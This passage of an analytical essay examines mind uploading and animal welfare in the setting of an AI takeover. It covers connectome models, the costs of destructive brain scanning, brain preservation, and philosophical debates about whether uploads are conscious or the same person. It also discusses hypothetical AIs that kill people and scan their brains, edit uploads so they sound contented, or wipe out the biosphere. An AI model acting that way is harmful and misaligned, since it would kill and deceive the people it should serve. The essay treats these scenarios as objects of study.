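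*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, reports that Eon used the same kind of training to join its brain model to the body. The Decoder, however, had contrasted Eon's approach with projects that relied on such training. Srinivas Turaga, who studies connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network might make the body walk if connected to it this way. He couldn't tell whether Eon's was any better, because the company had not published enough detail about how it built the fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

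One test is to swap the fly's connectome for a random one and see whether the behaviour gets worse. If it doesn't, the behaviour comes from the training rather than the fly's wiring. Without a test like this, people watching Eon's video can't tell which of the two produces the behaviour, and a person watching an uploaded relative walk and talk couldn't either.

Emulating a fly may also require copying more than its brain. A map of the fly's entire nervous system appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the fly's behaviour depends on local circuits spread through that system as well as on central control. The roadmap assumes that an emulation needs the brain and only some parts of the body. For people, those parts might have to include the spinal cord, which an AI that collected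 only heads would miss.

Larger models exist, but none copies an individual brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which its builders assembled from databases of cell types and connections. Zanichelli and colleagues describe another with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. It needed 14,012 graphics processors and ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Its builders used brain scans to estimate how likely any two regions were to be connected, so the individual connections don't reproduce those of any real person. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a new project to train a model of the human brain on five years of fresh data, and on doubts about its feasibility. Even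 if the project works, its model could predict brain activity well without containing anyone's memories.

### Eight billion scans

Every method that can map a whole brain down to its synapses destroys it. Light scatters in living tissue, so researchers can see single neurons only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres in a mouse's brain. MRI can image the whole head but can't resolve individual cells. X-rays can image thick pieces of tissue, but researchers who used them to see synapses first had to freeze the tissue in a radiation-resistant resin. A superintelligence might build machines small enough to move through a living brain and record it from inside, but nobody has a working design for one.

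Destructive scanning is also very slow. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse's brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger, so it would take 300,000 microscope-years. To scan eight billion brains within a year, an AI would need 2.4 quadrillion microscopes. If each weighed a tonne, they would use about one part in 140,000 of Mercury's mass. An AI could not supply that much material just after taking over, but it could once it was taking Mercury apart.

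Better methods would reduce these numbers. The Wellcome estimate put the mouse project at up to 17 years, with as much as $21 billion for correcting the tracing alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that about five years and $100 million would now be enough. One reason is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until its finest parts are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Another is PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google that checks about 67,200 cubic microns of traced tissue an hour. That is fast by past standards, but checking a human brain at that rate would take about two million years, so an AI would have to run a great many copies.

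A third advance gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, which makes the neuron much easier to trace. In mice, viruses carry the genes for these proteins into the living brain, so an AI using this method on people would have to infect them before killing them.

The images would also take far more storage than the finished uploads. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for one human brain, enough to fill at least 67 million 30-terabyte drives. That is about 250,000 times the size of the roadmap's level-4 record. An AI would presumably trace each brain during scanning and delete most of the images.

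If the AI can preserve brains quickly, though, it can wait to scan them until it has enough microscopes, even if that takes a thousand years.

### How long does a brain last?

When the heart stops, a person loses consciousness within seconds, and the brain's cells run out of energy within minutes. The cells then swell, and their own enzymes start to digest them. The brain's structure lasts longer, and researchers can still recognize synapses several hours after death, or later if the brain has been kept cold. In 2019 a team at Yale restored circulation and some cell activity in pigs' brains four hours after death, but detected no organized electrical activity. Damage builds up gradually over hours and days, faster in warm bodies than in cold ones, and nobody knows how much of it would make a memory unreadable.

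Chemical preservation can stop the decay. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, a method they tested on rabbits and pigs. They pumped glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place, through the animals' blood vessels. Then they added an antifreeze and cooled the brains to −135°C, at which point the tissue turns glassy without forming ice. Electron microscope images of the rewarmed brains showed well-preserved synapses and traceable connections. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded the work a prize for the rabbit brain in 2016 and another for the pig brain in 2018.

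The method kills the brain irreversibly, because the chemical bonds can't be undone. It also loses whatever the neurons were doing at the time, but that may not matter much. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake up with their old memories, which suggests that long-term memory is stored in the brain's structure. However, the judges examined samples rather than tracing a whole brain, and no one has read a memory out of a preserved brain.

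The animals were also healthy and under anaesthetic when the procedure began, and the fixative reached the brain through working blood vessels. After death, clots and swelling block the vessels, so the same treatment reaches less of the tissue. This is a problem for the AI in *AI 2027*, which kills most people within hours. If it had six hours before the damage became serious, and a robot needed one hour to reach and preserve each brain, it would need 1.3 billion robots in the right places. It would get much better records by capturing people alive and preserving them under anaesthetic, but that would be slower, and people would resist.

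### Rebuilding people from records

Most people who have died left no preserved brain. Some people hope a superintelligence could rebuild the dead from what they left behind. Ray Kurzweil, for example, has kept boxes of his late father's papers for this purpose.

Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to explain the difficulty. The model might reproduce the person's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned, it would probably make up a memory, while a true emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

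The best case for reconstruction starts from a very low estimate of how much a person knows. The roadmap cites a 1986 study by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated from memory experiments that people store about two bits a second while awake. That adds up to 1.5 × 10⁹ bits over a lifetime, less than the video file of a feature film. If a person's memories contain no more than that, a large enough archive might seem to cover them.

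Diaries and video probably wouldn't capture enough of a person to replace a brain scan. A diary of 1,000 words a day for 60 years would run to about 130 million characters. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character once its predictable patterns are removed, so the diary would hold less than a tenth of Landauer's estimate and about a 500-millionth of the roadmap's level-4 record. Constant video would contain far more data, but it would mostly show what happened around the person, and two people at the same dinner can remember different parts of it.

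DNA adds limited information about an individual. A human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, but nearly all of them are the same in everyone, and none record what a person learned. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even genetically identical mice raised in standard conditions have lasting differences in personality.

An enormous number of different brains would fit all the evidence, so a superintelligence searching for the right one would have no way to identify it. It could pick a likely candidate, and the person's friends might never notice a mistake. The result would be somebody who could have written the diary, and that may be what some grieving relatives want. Records would be more useful for repairing a damaged scan, where the AI might use them to determine which of a few possible versions of a memory was right.

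### What more intelligence could fix

A lack of labour, money or knowledge accounts for much of what holds researchers back, and a superintelligence would have less trouble with all three. It could trace neurons without human help, build billions of microscopes and learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues want to work out this last problem first in worms, flies and young zebrafish, where researchers can record much of the nervous system as well as map it. An AI would need to learn such rules only once to apply them to every human brain it had preserved.

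Even a superintelligence can't recover details of a brain if it has no evidence of them. If the strength of a synapse depended on a protein that broke down before the fixative arrived, and nothing else in the tissue reveals that strength, the AI can only guess. Likewise, if two different people would have left identical remains and records, the AI couldn't tell which of them existed. For somebody who was cremated, physics may in principle preserve every detail, but the details are now scattered through smoke, warm air and light. Some of that light has already left Earth, and no probe can catch up with it.

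## Would an uploaded person survive the process?

Suppose a superintelligence scans the retired bus driver in perfect detail, destroying his brain in the process, and runs the upload without errors. He might still be dead, for either of two reasons. The upload might have no experiences, so that it talks about missing his daughter but feels nothing. Or it might be conscious but be a new person who has his memories.

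The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates these possibilities because ruling out one doesn't rule out the other. A molecule-for-molecule twin of the driver would be just as conscious as he is, but killing the driver would still end his life, even if the twin survived.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. The claim that an upload on an ordinary computer would be conscious relies on a narrower version of this view, computational functionalism, which holds that running the right computation is enough for consciousness.

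Chalmers's argument for functionalism starts with a slow upload. Tiny devices replace a person's neurons one at a time, and each device responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron did. The person goes on chatting as usual, because everything that controls speech works as it did before. By the time no neurons are left, the person's consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout.

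If consciousness vanished suddenly, a single replacement ended a full mental life. We could then divide that replacement into ten smaller ones and ask again which of them did it. Unless consciousness faded gradually over these smaller steps, we eventually have to conclude that replacing a single neuron, or a fragment of one, ended it, which is very hard to believe.

If his consciousness faded, at some stage he saw only in black and white. He would still have described a passing bus as red and sincerely believed that he saw it in colour. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone who is thinking normally could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that consciousness would remain, and that a complete upload would be conscious too.

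The philosopher Ned Block objects that this argument assumes what it is trying to prove. If consciousness depends on living cells, then replacing them would change the driver's experience, however odd that sounds. People can also fail to notice changes in their experience. That reply weakens the argument, though failing to notice the loss of all colour would be a much bigger mistake than the ones people usually make.

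Godfrey-Smith (2023) calls fading an odd thing to be committed to, but he has also questioned whether the replacement could happen as described. He argues that artificial parts would inevitably work differently from living ones, so the person's behaviour would change too. Chalmers assumes perfect replacements are possible, so his conclusion applies only to uploads that meet that standard.

### Does consciousness require life?

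The philosopher John Searle held that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's biology, a view he called biological naturalism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the same term for the claim that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

Seth starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Many of these predictions are about the body and help keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks moods and emotions are how this regulation feels to the animal. Every cell, including every neuron, also works to stay alive, and Seth doubts that anyone could separate the brain's signalling from that work.

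Some neurons, for example, seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. Others use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Seth calls that infeasible, but an AI with a Dyson swarm might be able to simulate the gas along with the neurons.

Even then, Seth would object that simulating a thing doesn't usually produce it. For example, a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Someone in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a LessWrong post, answers that a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or addition, and neither example settles the question.

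In a later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth says that people who hope to live on in very detailed brain simulations are close to contradicting themselves. He argues that if so much detail is needed, something besides computation probably matters, and the simulation is no more likely to produce a person than a weather simulation is to produce a hailstorm. This goes too far. An emulation may well have to include the neurons' chemistry, but the chemistry might matter only because it affects which neurons fire. In that case, a computer could capture what matters by simulating the chemistry too.

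His more interesting point is that a program is the same program whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps, while a living brain decays if it stops working. If computation is all that matters, running the bus driver slowly to save power would make no difference to him. But if experience depends on processes that unfold continuously in physical time, slowing him down might change his experience or end it.

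Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that biological naturalism is a minority view. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel divides the view into two kinds and finds neither entirely compelling. But if Seth is right, no amount of extra detail would make an upload on an ordinary computer conscious. The machine would have to be alive in some sense, though not necessarily made of carbon.

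### When the hardware decides

Integrated information theory gives a third answer. It holds that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects in a physical system, one that can't be reduced to the separate contributions of its parts. On this theory, a network with the right physical loops has some consciousness, whatever it is made of, but a network in which signals only move forwards has none.

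The theory applies to the physical machine, not the program it runs. An ordinary processor runs a brain model by fetching numbers from memory, updating them and writing them back, so its circuits don't act on one another as the driver's neurons did. Under the theory, his upload would not have his experiences on such a machine, but it might on one with a separate physical component for every neuron, connected in the same pattern. Both machines could produce the same conversation with his daughter, word for word.

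Under this theory, the design of the computronium would determine whether uploaded people survive. The most efficient layout might be one in which nobody is conscious, and an AI that chose it would have no reason to notice. However, Seth describes the theory as intensely controversial, and an AI might not believe it.

### Would it be the same person?

Suppose the upload is conscious. Whether it is the bus driver depends on what makes anyone the same person from one year to the next.

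On the bodily view, also called the biological view, a person survives only if their brain or living body does. The driver therefore dies when the AI destroys his brain. On the psychological view, he survives if his memories, intentions and character continue in the right way, with later mental states caused by earlier ones. A good upload could satisfy that. On the further-fact view, identity is something beyond all physical and psychological connections, such as having the same soul. A perfect upload might or might not have it, and we couldn't tell by examining the upload.

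These views differ more clearly in a harder case. An AI scans the driver, destroys his brain, and starts one copy the next morning. A century later, it starts a second copy from the same file. By then, the first copy has lived in a simulated city for a hundred years and barely remembers driving a bus. The second copy thinks only a day has passed since the scan and wants to know where his daughter is.

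This case is easy on the bodily view, because the driver died at the scan and both copies are new people. It is a problem for the psychological view, on which either copy alone would count as him. If the early copy and the late copy are both the driver, they must be the same person as each other. But they aren't, since they have different thoughts and one could die while the other lived.

One answer is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. But it's hard to say which copy that is, because the early copy began first and has lived as the driver ever since, while the late copy is much more like the man who was scanned. This answer also makes survival depend on outside events. If the late copy is the closer one, whether the early copy has been the driver all along depends on whether the AI starts another program a hundred years later. Chalmers notes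 that some people will find this dependence unacceptable.

On the further-fact view, the driver could be the early copy, the late one or neither. If he has a soul that can't divide, it has gone to at most one of them, though each will be equally sure of having it.

Derek Parfit proposed a different solution in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined doctors separating the two hemispheres of a person's brain and putting each into a different body. Both resulting people go on living with much of the original's psychology. He argued that neither is identical to the original, but that the original's psychological connection with both is what matters, not identity. On this view, the bus driver can look forward to both lives, and the scan is about as good for him as ordinary survival, even though neither copy is him.

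In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing types from tokens. If a novelist's manuscript burns after two copies are printed, the novel (the type) still exists, although the manuscript (the token) does not. Walker thinks saving the type can be worth losing the token.

Parfit's answer seems the best of these for addressing the driver's fears about the future, since it explains why a second copy shouldn't cancel the good of the first. It's less helpful with everything else that depends on who he is. For example, both copies may claim his house and his marriage, and somebody has to decide between them. A person who cares about *this* life continuing also may not be consoled to learn that two people very like them will be happy.

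### Slow replacement and fast replacement

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan feel better about gradual replacement. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose brain becomes electronic at 1% a month for 100 months. Changing 1% of a brain doesn't seem to turn someone into a different person, so Dave is the same person at the end of each month as he was at the start. Identity carries over from month to month, so he is still Dave after 100 months.

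An opponent can say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies a little each month. But ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, so by that reasoning everyone might be slowly dying too.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives when it takes months, he presumably survives when it takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. The limit of this series is an instant replacement, which amounts to a destructive scan. Anyone who accepts the slow version and rejects the instant one has to explain what changes along the way. Chalmers thinks the best explanation is that the half-replaced stages matter, because they carry the person from one system to the next. Similarly, most people would say a ship is still the same ship after workers replace its planks one by one, but a replica built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

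Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject this difference and treat the two procedures as equivalent for identity. The philosopher Susan Schneider also treats them alike, but she doubts that a person would survive either. One of her objections is that people, like other objects, move through space along a continuous path, whereas an upload appears in a computer that could be anywhere, or in several computers at once. She and Joseph Corabi have argued that gradual replacement faces the same problems. The objection about location seems weaker there, though, since the new parts could sit in the same skull and take over while the person is awake.

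Chalmers is fairly confident that gradual uploading would preserve a person. He leans towards thinking that a destructive scan would too, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to have one. Gradual uploading requires a living person, so the AI in *AI 2027*, which kills people before it scans them, couldn't use it.

### What philosophers and the public think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers, "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe, 2020 edition* (2021), 54% said death.

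That is a majority, but a philosopher could answer "death" either because computers can't be conscious or because a conscious copy would be somebody else. The question also doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual. It was one of 60 extra questions that only a sixth of the 1,785 respondents had to answer, although many others chose to.

The survey's question about teleportation helps separate the reasons. In that scenario, a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. The duplicate has a living brain, so its consciousness isn't in much doubt. Even so, 40% of respondents said the person dies, and 35% said the person survives. The share answering "death" was 14 percentage points higher for uploading, which may reflect doubts about whether computers can be conscious, though the two questions didn't go to exactly the same people.

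Philosophers' answers also correlated with their general views of identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of those who held the psychological view thought a teleported person survives, compared with 12% of those who held the biological view. The psychological view was again the most popular in 2020, at 44%, followed by the biological view at 19% and the further-fact view at 15%.

Research on the general public has looked more at whether people approve of uploading than at whether they think it would work. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, found the least moral approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered. Earlier research linked fear of death to more approval. Somebody could disapprove of uploading while expecting to survive it, so these results don't show how many people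 would see a mass upload as a mass killing.

In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. People interested in cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains for later revival, are an unusual group, and neither they nor the philosophers have any experience of uploading.

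### Extinction with an archive

If uploads are not conscious, an AI that scans everyone and destroys their bodies has caused human extinction and kept detailed records of the people who died. No one would experience anything in a simulation run from those records, even if it included concerts, arguments and weddings, and even if a program with the bus driver's voice told visitors that he had been frightened of the scan but was glad he went through with it.

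An accurate emulation would behave like the original person, including by saying that it was conscious, so observers couldn't tell from its behavior whether it was. The upload couldn't warn them, because if it had no experiences, it couldn't notice that anything was missing, and if its experience had partly faded, it would, by Chalmers's reasoning, still believe that nothing had changed. The AI might not know either. It could predict very well what uploads do and still have no evidence about what they feel, especially if it has never felt anything itself.

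Greenblatt's estimate of deaths in a takeover excludes people who would accept being uploaded. If uploads aren't conscious, it should include all of them.

Seth suggests that the impression of consciousness might be impossible to shake off, just as two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after you measure them. Chalmers expects most people to be convinced once their friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and still seem normal. He may well be right about how people would react, but they would react the same way if he were wrong about consciousness.

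### Could anyone find out?

Testimony from early uploads would reveal some failures. If the first volunteers said that music had become noise or that they couldn't remember their mothers, the copying would have gone wrong. Good reports would be much weaker evidence that the volunteers had survived, since an accurate copy of a person who talks about feelings will talk about feelings too, whether or not it has any. The AI could also edit an upload until it sounded contented.

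Gradual replacement could test Seth's claim that no silicon part can do everything a neuron does. Surgeons, or an AI, could replace a small region of somebody's visual cortex and look for changes in what the person can see and do. If every attempt failed, that would support the biological view. If the replacements worked perfectly, Seth would lose one of his arguments, but he could still say that a perfect functional substitute needn't feel anything.

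A reversible trial, in which a volunteer switches to the artificial region for an hour and then switches back, could not show whether they saw colours during that hour. The artificial region would store memories exactly as the living one would have, so the volunteer would remember seeing colours whether or not they saw any. A patient who wakes from an anaesthetic can report a gap because the brain stopped storing memories in the normal way, but in this trial memory storage would continue as normal.

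The trial would be even less useful for questions of identity. If a nondestructive scan produced a copy that lived for a week and then sent its memories back, the driver would remember that week but still not know whether he would have survived if the AI had destroyed his brain on Monday.

A well-tested theory of consciousness might do better. Researchers could check it against sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury in people, then apply it to machines. Seth hopes the mystery will shrink as scientists get better at predicting and controlling particular features of experience. But a theory that fits every living brain could still be wrong about computers, because nobody could independently check whether a computer is conscious.

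An AI that cared about people but was unsure which theory of consciousness was right could choose hardware that would be safe under more than one. A machine that physically copied the brain's wiring might satisfy both functionalists and integrated information theorists. Only something alive would satisfy Seth, and the simplest way to meet his condition is to leave people in their bodies. If Greenblatt is right, sheltering living people as a precaution would take barely more of an AI's resources than uploading them.

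### The record nobody runs

A paused upload is an easier case, because these theories mostly agree that it isn't conscious. Functionalists tie consciousness to what a system does, and a stored record does nothing. Biological naturalists won't count it as conscious because it has no metabolism. Integrated information theory requires a causal structure that a file describing the brain's wiring doesn't have.

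The record may still contain much of the person. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that 312 neuroscientists largely agreed that memories have a physical basis and don't depend on activity that stops when a brain is preserved. But they didn't agree on what that basis is, and storing a person's memories is different from enabling that person to remember them.

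An AI could put two people under anaesthetic, then kill one without keeping any record and scan the other's brain, destroy it, and store a file that it never runs. Neither person would experience anything again. If the first has died, it is hard to see how the second has fared any better. Even a painless death in one's sleep takes away all the days the person would otherwise have had.

A paused upload differs from ordinary death because the pause might end. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma, and an optimist about uploading could say the same of starting a stored file. A pessimist would say that the person died during the scan and that running the file can only create someone new.

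Even on an optimistic view of uploading, the value of being stored as a file depends on the chance that someone will run it. If each century there is a 1% chance that someone deletes the file and a 0.1% chance that someone runs it, the person has about a one-in-eleven chance of ever waking.

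## What would happen to animals?

After an AI takeover, the AI would use the sunlight, land and minerals that living things need, and it would be much better at getting them. Nature would therefore not have the same chance to recover that some people who expect humanity to destroy itself take comfort in. They imagine that after a nuclear war, forests would grow over the ruined cities and the surviving animals would have the planet to themselves.

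An indifferent AI that wiped out people would therefore probably wipe out nearly everything else, though perhaps not immediately. One writer who makes this argument puts the chance that nature would survive if the AI killed every human at under 0.1%. A critic puts it at around 1%, but at tens of percent if the AI killed most people and kept a few alive.

Animals can't build a rival superintelligence, so an AI that killed humans in self-defence would have no such reason to kill animals, and could ignore them until it wanted their land. Conservation might also be a fairly simple goal for an AI to pick up in training. But an AI that cared enough to protect nature would probably keep some people too, so nature is unlikely to survive without people. It is easier to imagine people surviving without nature because, as Greenblatt points out, an AI could shelter people while it boiled the oceans.

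Farmed animals would be among the first to die if a takeover killed people suddenly. Chickens and pigs in closed sheds rely on workers and machines for water, food and fresh air, and most would die within days.

### Darkness and heat

If an AI's swarm enclosed the Sun completely, photosynthesis would stop. The Earth might also freeze, as Drescher expects in *Welfare Biology and AI* (2026), depending on where the swarm sends its waste heat. The swarm must eventually give off as much energy as it absorbs. If it radiated that energy evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now receives in sunlight, and could be dark without freezing. The Earth would freeze if the AI pointed the swarm's radiators elsewhere or beamed the energy away.

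Plants would die in either case. Life in the open ocean would collapse first, because it depends on microscopic algae that live for days and store very little energy. The small animals that graze on them would starve within weeks, followed by fish, seabirds and whales. Life on land has larger reserves in seeds, roots, wood and dead leaves. Deer might last for weeks or months, and scavengers would have plenty of food for a while. On a warm, dark planet, the fungi and beetles that feed on dead wood could continue for years. Hardly anything would suffocate, since the decay of all the living matter on Earth would use up only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the air.

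Something similar happened 66 million years ago, when soot and dust from an asteroid impact darkened the sky, perhaps for a year or two. About three-quarters of species died out. The others survived partly because the sunlight returned.

Animals around hot vents on the seabed eat bacteria that live on chemicals in the water. Most of these animals still need oxygen that algae and plants produced, so they would outlast the fish but eventually die out. Some microbes deep in the Earth's crust get their energy from reactions between rock and water, so the loss of the Sun would hardly affect them.

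Waste heat from an AI would kill most large animals directly, before it killed most land plants. Sciworthy reports on a study of the far future in which most land plants die once the surface averages 50°C, and all of them by 65°C. To reach those temperatures, an AI would have to add waste heat equal to about 58% and 90% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If its energy use doubled every year, its waste heat would rise from the first level to the second in less than eight months, though the planet would take longer to warm. Bacteria would survive longest, especially underground, because heat takes about 30,000 years to spread through a kilometre of rock.

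Life has survived a takeover of the planet before. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began filling the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time. Organisms that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts. But an AI mining the planet for rock could dig up that mud, which the oxygen-producing bacteria could not do.

### How many animals are there?

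The figures below are rough, and those for fish and insects could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Animals | Number alive at once | Number for each human |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4 |
| Wild land mammals | 10¹¹ | 12 |
| Fish | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 1,000 to 125,000 |
| Insects | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 125 million to 1.2 billion |
| Soil mites and springtails | 10¹⁹ | 1.2 billion |
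| Krill, copepods and other marine arthropods | 10²⁰ | 12 billion |
| Nematodes (tiny worms) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 190 billion |

Wild mammals outnumber farmed animals, but most are small, like bats and mice, and livestock together weigh more than ten times as much. Almost all animals are too small for most people to notice, so any argument that counts each animal equally mostly concerns nematodes.

### Would an AI bother to scan them?

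An AI would have less reason to scan animals than to scan people. Animals have nothing to offer it except information, and it could learn most of what it wanted to know about squirrels from a few of them. Aliens who would trade for records of humans might also want records of octopuses, but probably not of every octopus.

Animals also can't consent. Greenblatt counts uploaded people as survivors if they would accept being uploaded after thinking it over, and a sheep can't think it over. Someone would have to decide for it, as owners and vets do now. Destructively scanning a healthy sheep seems hard to justify unless it would otherwise die.

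Despite their numbers, wild mammals would be relatively quick to scan. By the Wellcome estimate, a mouse's brain takes 100 microscope-years. If most wild mammals have brains of about that size, all 100 billion would take 10¹³ microscope-years, less than half a percent of the time needed for eight billion people. A fruit fly's brain is several thousand times smaller than a mouse's and might take five days, but scanning 10¹⁸ insects at that rate would take about six times as long as scanning all of humanity. The AI would also have to catch the insects, which would take a billion robots 32 years if each caught one per second.

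Keeping only genomes would be far easier. There may be nearly nine million species of animals, plants, fungi and other complex life, most of which nobody has described. If every species had a genome as long as ours, storing one genome for each would take about 6,500 terabytes, less than the roadmap's level-4 record of a single person. The archive in *AI 2027* consists mostly of genomes.

A genome doesn't contain what animals learn from one another, such as whale songs or the migration routes that young cranes learn from older ones. To make an elephant from its genome, an AI would also need a suitable egg cell and something that works like an elephant's womb. Archiving genomes does nothing for the elephants that died. Keeping a few live animals would preserve more, but a small population becomes inbred, and a zoo cannot hold everything that lives in a forest.

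An AI with a Dyson swarm could instead run every animal as software, but this would take more of the swarm than leaving the Earth its sunlight. Drescher estimates that all living animals have about 10²⁵ neurons, some 15,000 times as many as all people have. At ten million operations a second for each neuron, running them would take about one part in 1.3 billion of the swarm. A moving gap to let sunlight reach the Earth would take only one part in 2.2 billion. A living reserve would also keep the plants, the microbes and the animals' actual bodies, so an AI that valued animals at all would have little reason to prefer the software.

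### An AI that wants to help wild animals

An AI that cared about animals might not leave them alone. If a fish lays a million eggs in her lifetime and the population is stable, on average two of her offspring live long enough to breed. The others starve, fall ill or get eaten, mostly within days. Many insects and other small animals reproduce in much the same way, so a typical wild animal may die very young.

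Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, concludes that nature probably contains more suffering than happiness. He has argued that habitat loss generally reduces suffering because fewer animals are born. The philosopher David Pearce instead wants people to use genetic engineering and contraception to phase out suffering in all sentient animals, including the suffering that predators cause.

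Bruers (2025), in *Should we consider the welfare of small soil animals?*, points out that soil animals such as nematodes are so numerous that if their lives are even slightly bad on average, their total suffering could easily exceed that of all farmed animals. Drescher expects that an AI built to minimise suffering would design ecosystems of long-lived animals that have few young, or would eliminate ecosystems altogether if it decided that wild lives were bad overall. Eliminating ecosystems would leave the Earth about as empty as an AI that cared nothing for animals would.

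The effect on animals would depend on how the superintelligence reduced their numbers. If it shaded the land so that less grew, fewer animals would be born. If it used poison and left the food in place, the survivors would keep breeding, and each year more animals might be born only to be poisoned.

The evidence that these lives are bad is very weak. Vasco Grilo, who has tried to compare welfare across species, puts the chance that a nematode's life is bad overall at about 59%, a mite's at 56% and a springtail's at 55%. For fish, the answer partly depends on when feeling begins. If trout can feel in the egg, a huge number of them have very short lives. If feeling begins a few days after hatching, many of those trout die without ever feeling anything, and the average life among those that do feel looks much longer.

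A superintelligence might make better estimates. If its own estimate were near 55%, it would have a good reason not to end the biosphere, since it could do that later but couldn't bring back the animals it had killed. But if the animals' lives really are bad, more animals would suffer while it waited. A smaller change, such as helping fish to have fewer young that live longer, would be easier to test and to reverse.

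Other objections to ending nature don't depend on how animals feel. Biocentrists hold that every living thing matters because it is alive. *Ecocentrism vs. Anthropocentrism* traces one version to Albert Schweitzer, who taught reverence for all life. Ecocentrists hold that ecosystems, including their soil and water, also matter for their own sake. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold was an early influence on this view. *Thinking like a mountain* explains that his land ethic treats people as ordinary members of a community of living things, not its conquerors.

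Jebari and Sandberg (2022), in *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension*, describe the view of the philosopher Holmes Rolston III, who calls the extinction of a species a "super killing" because it ends a whole pattern of life. Rolston also thinks part of an ecosystem's value lies in its particular history. If he is right, a perfect replica of the Amazon grown from stored genomes would lack some of the original's value. He also accepts much of the pain in nature, because he thinks natural selection favours useful pain and nature would contain less value without it.

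Acting on this view can harm individual animals. Jebari and Sandberg mention the philosopher Oscar Horta's discussion of projects that reintroduce predators to protect plants by frightening grazing animals such as deer. These projects may benefit the ecosystem, but they make the deer live in fear.

The philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka have argued that wild animals have a right to live in their own way on their own territory, much as a sovereign people does. They think outsiders may help in some disasters but shouldn't take control. This argument from autonomy supports protecting deer but not redesigning them. It seems convincing for wolves and elephants, which make choices over many years, but much less so for a fish that lives for one day and gets little from sovereignty in that time. An AI could respect the wolves' way of life and still help the fish, though changing the fish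 would eventually affect everything that eats them.

### Could civilisation make the biosphere last longer?

Leaving nature alone would not preserve it forever. The Sun grows about 1% brighter every 100 million years. As the Earth warms, rain and rock remove more carbon dioxide from the air, until plants have too little to grow. Later the oceans evaporate. Jebari and Sandberg reviewed published estimates and considered it plausible that the biosphere has about 1.2 billion years left. Newer estimates are longer. ScienceAlert reports that plants should have enough carbon dioxide for at least 1.6 billion years, and Live Science's *Study suggests life on Earth has around 1.8 billion years left* quotes the astrobiologist Andrew Rushby warning that these are still broad estimates.

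Jebari and Sandberg argue that anyone who values the biosphere for its own sake should want industrial civilisation to survive, because nothing else now on Earth could protect life from the brightening Sun. A civilisation could put a shade between the Earth and the Sun. To offset the extra sunlight of the next billion years, it would have to add about one section a year, 100 metres on each side. They say each section would weigh 15 kilograms, though their total for a full-sized shade implies about 150. A space-faring civilisation could easily manage either weight, but keeping the shade in position for a billion years would be harder.

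This argument is about what is useful to the biosphere, so it doesn't assume that people matter, but it relies on them not destroying the biosphere before they can extend its life. Jebari and Sandberg think such destruction is unlikely because life has survived asteroids and could survive a nuclear winter, though they admit they can't prove it. They also concede that if civilisation were more likely to destroy the biosphere than to extend its life, ecocentrists might have reason to prefer civilisation's collapse.

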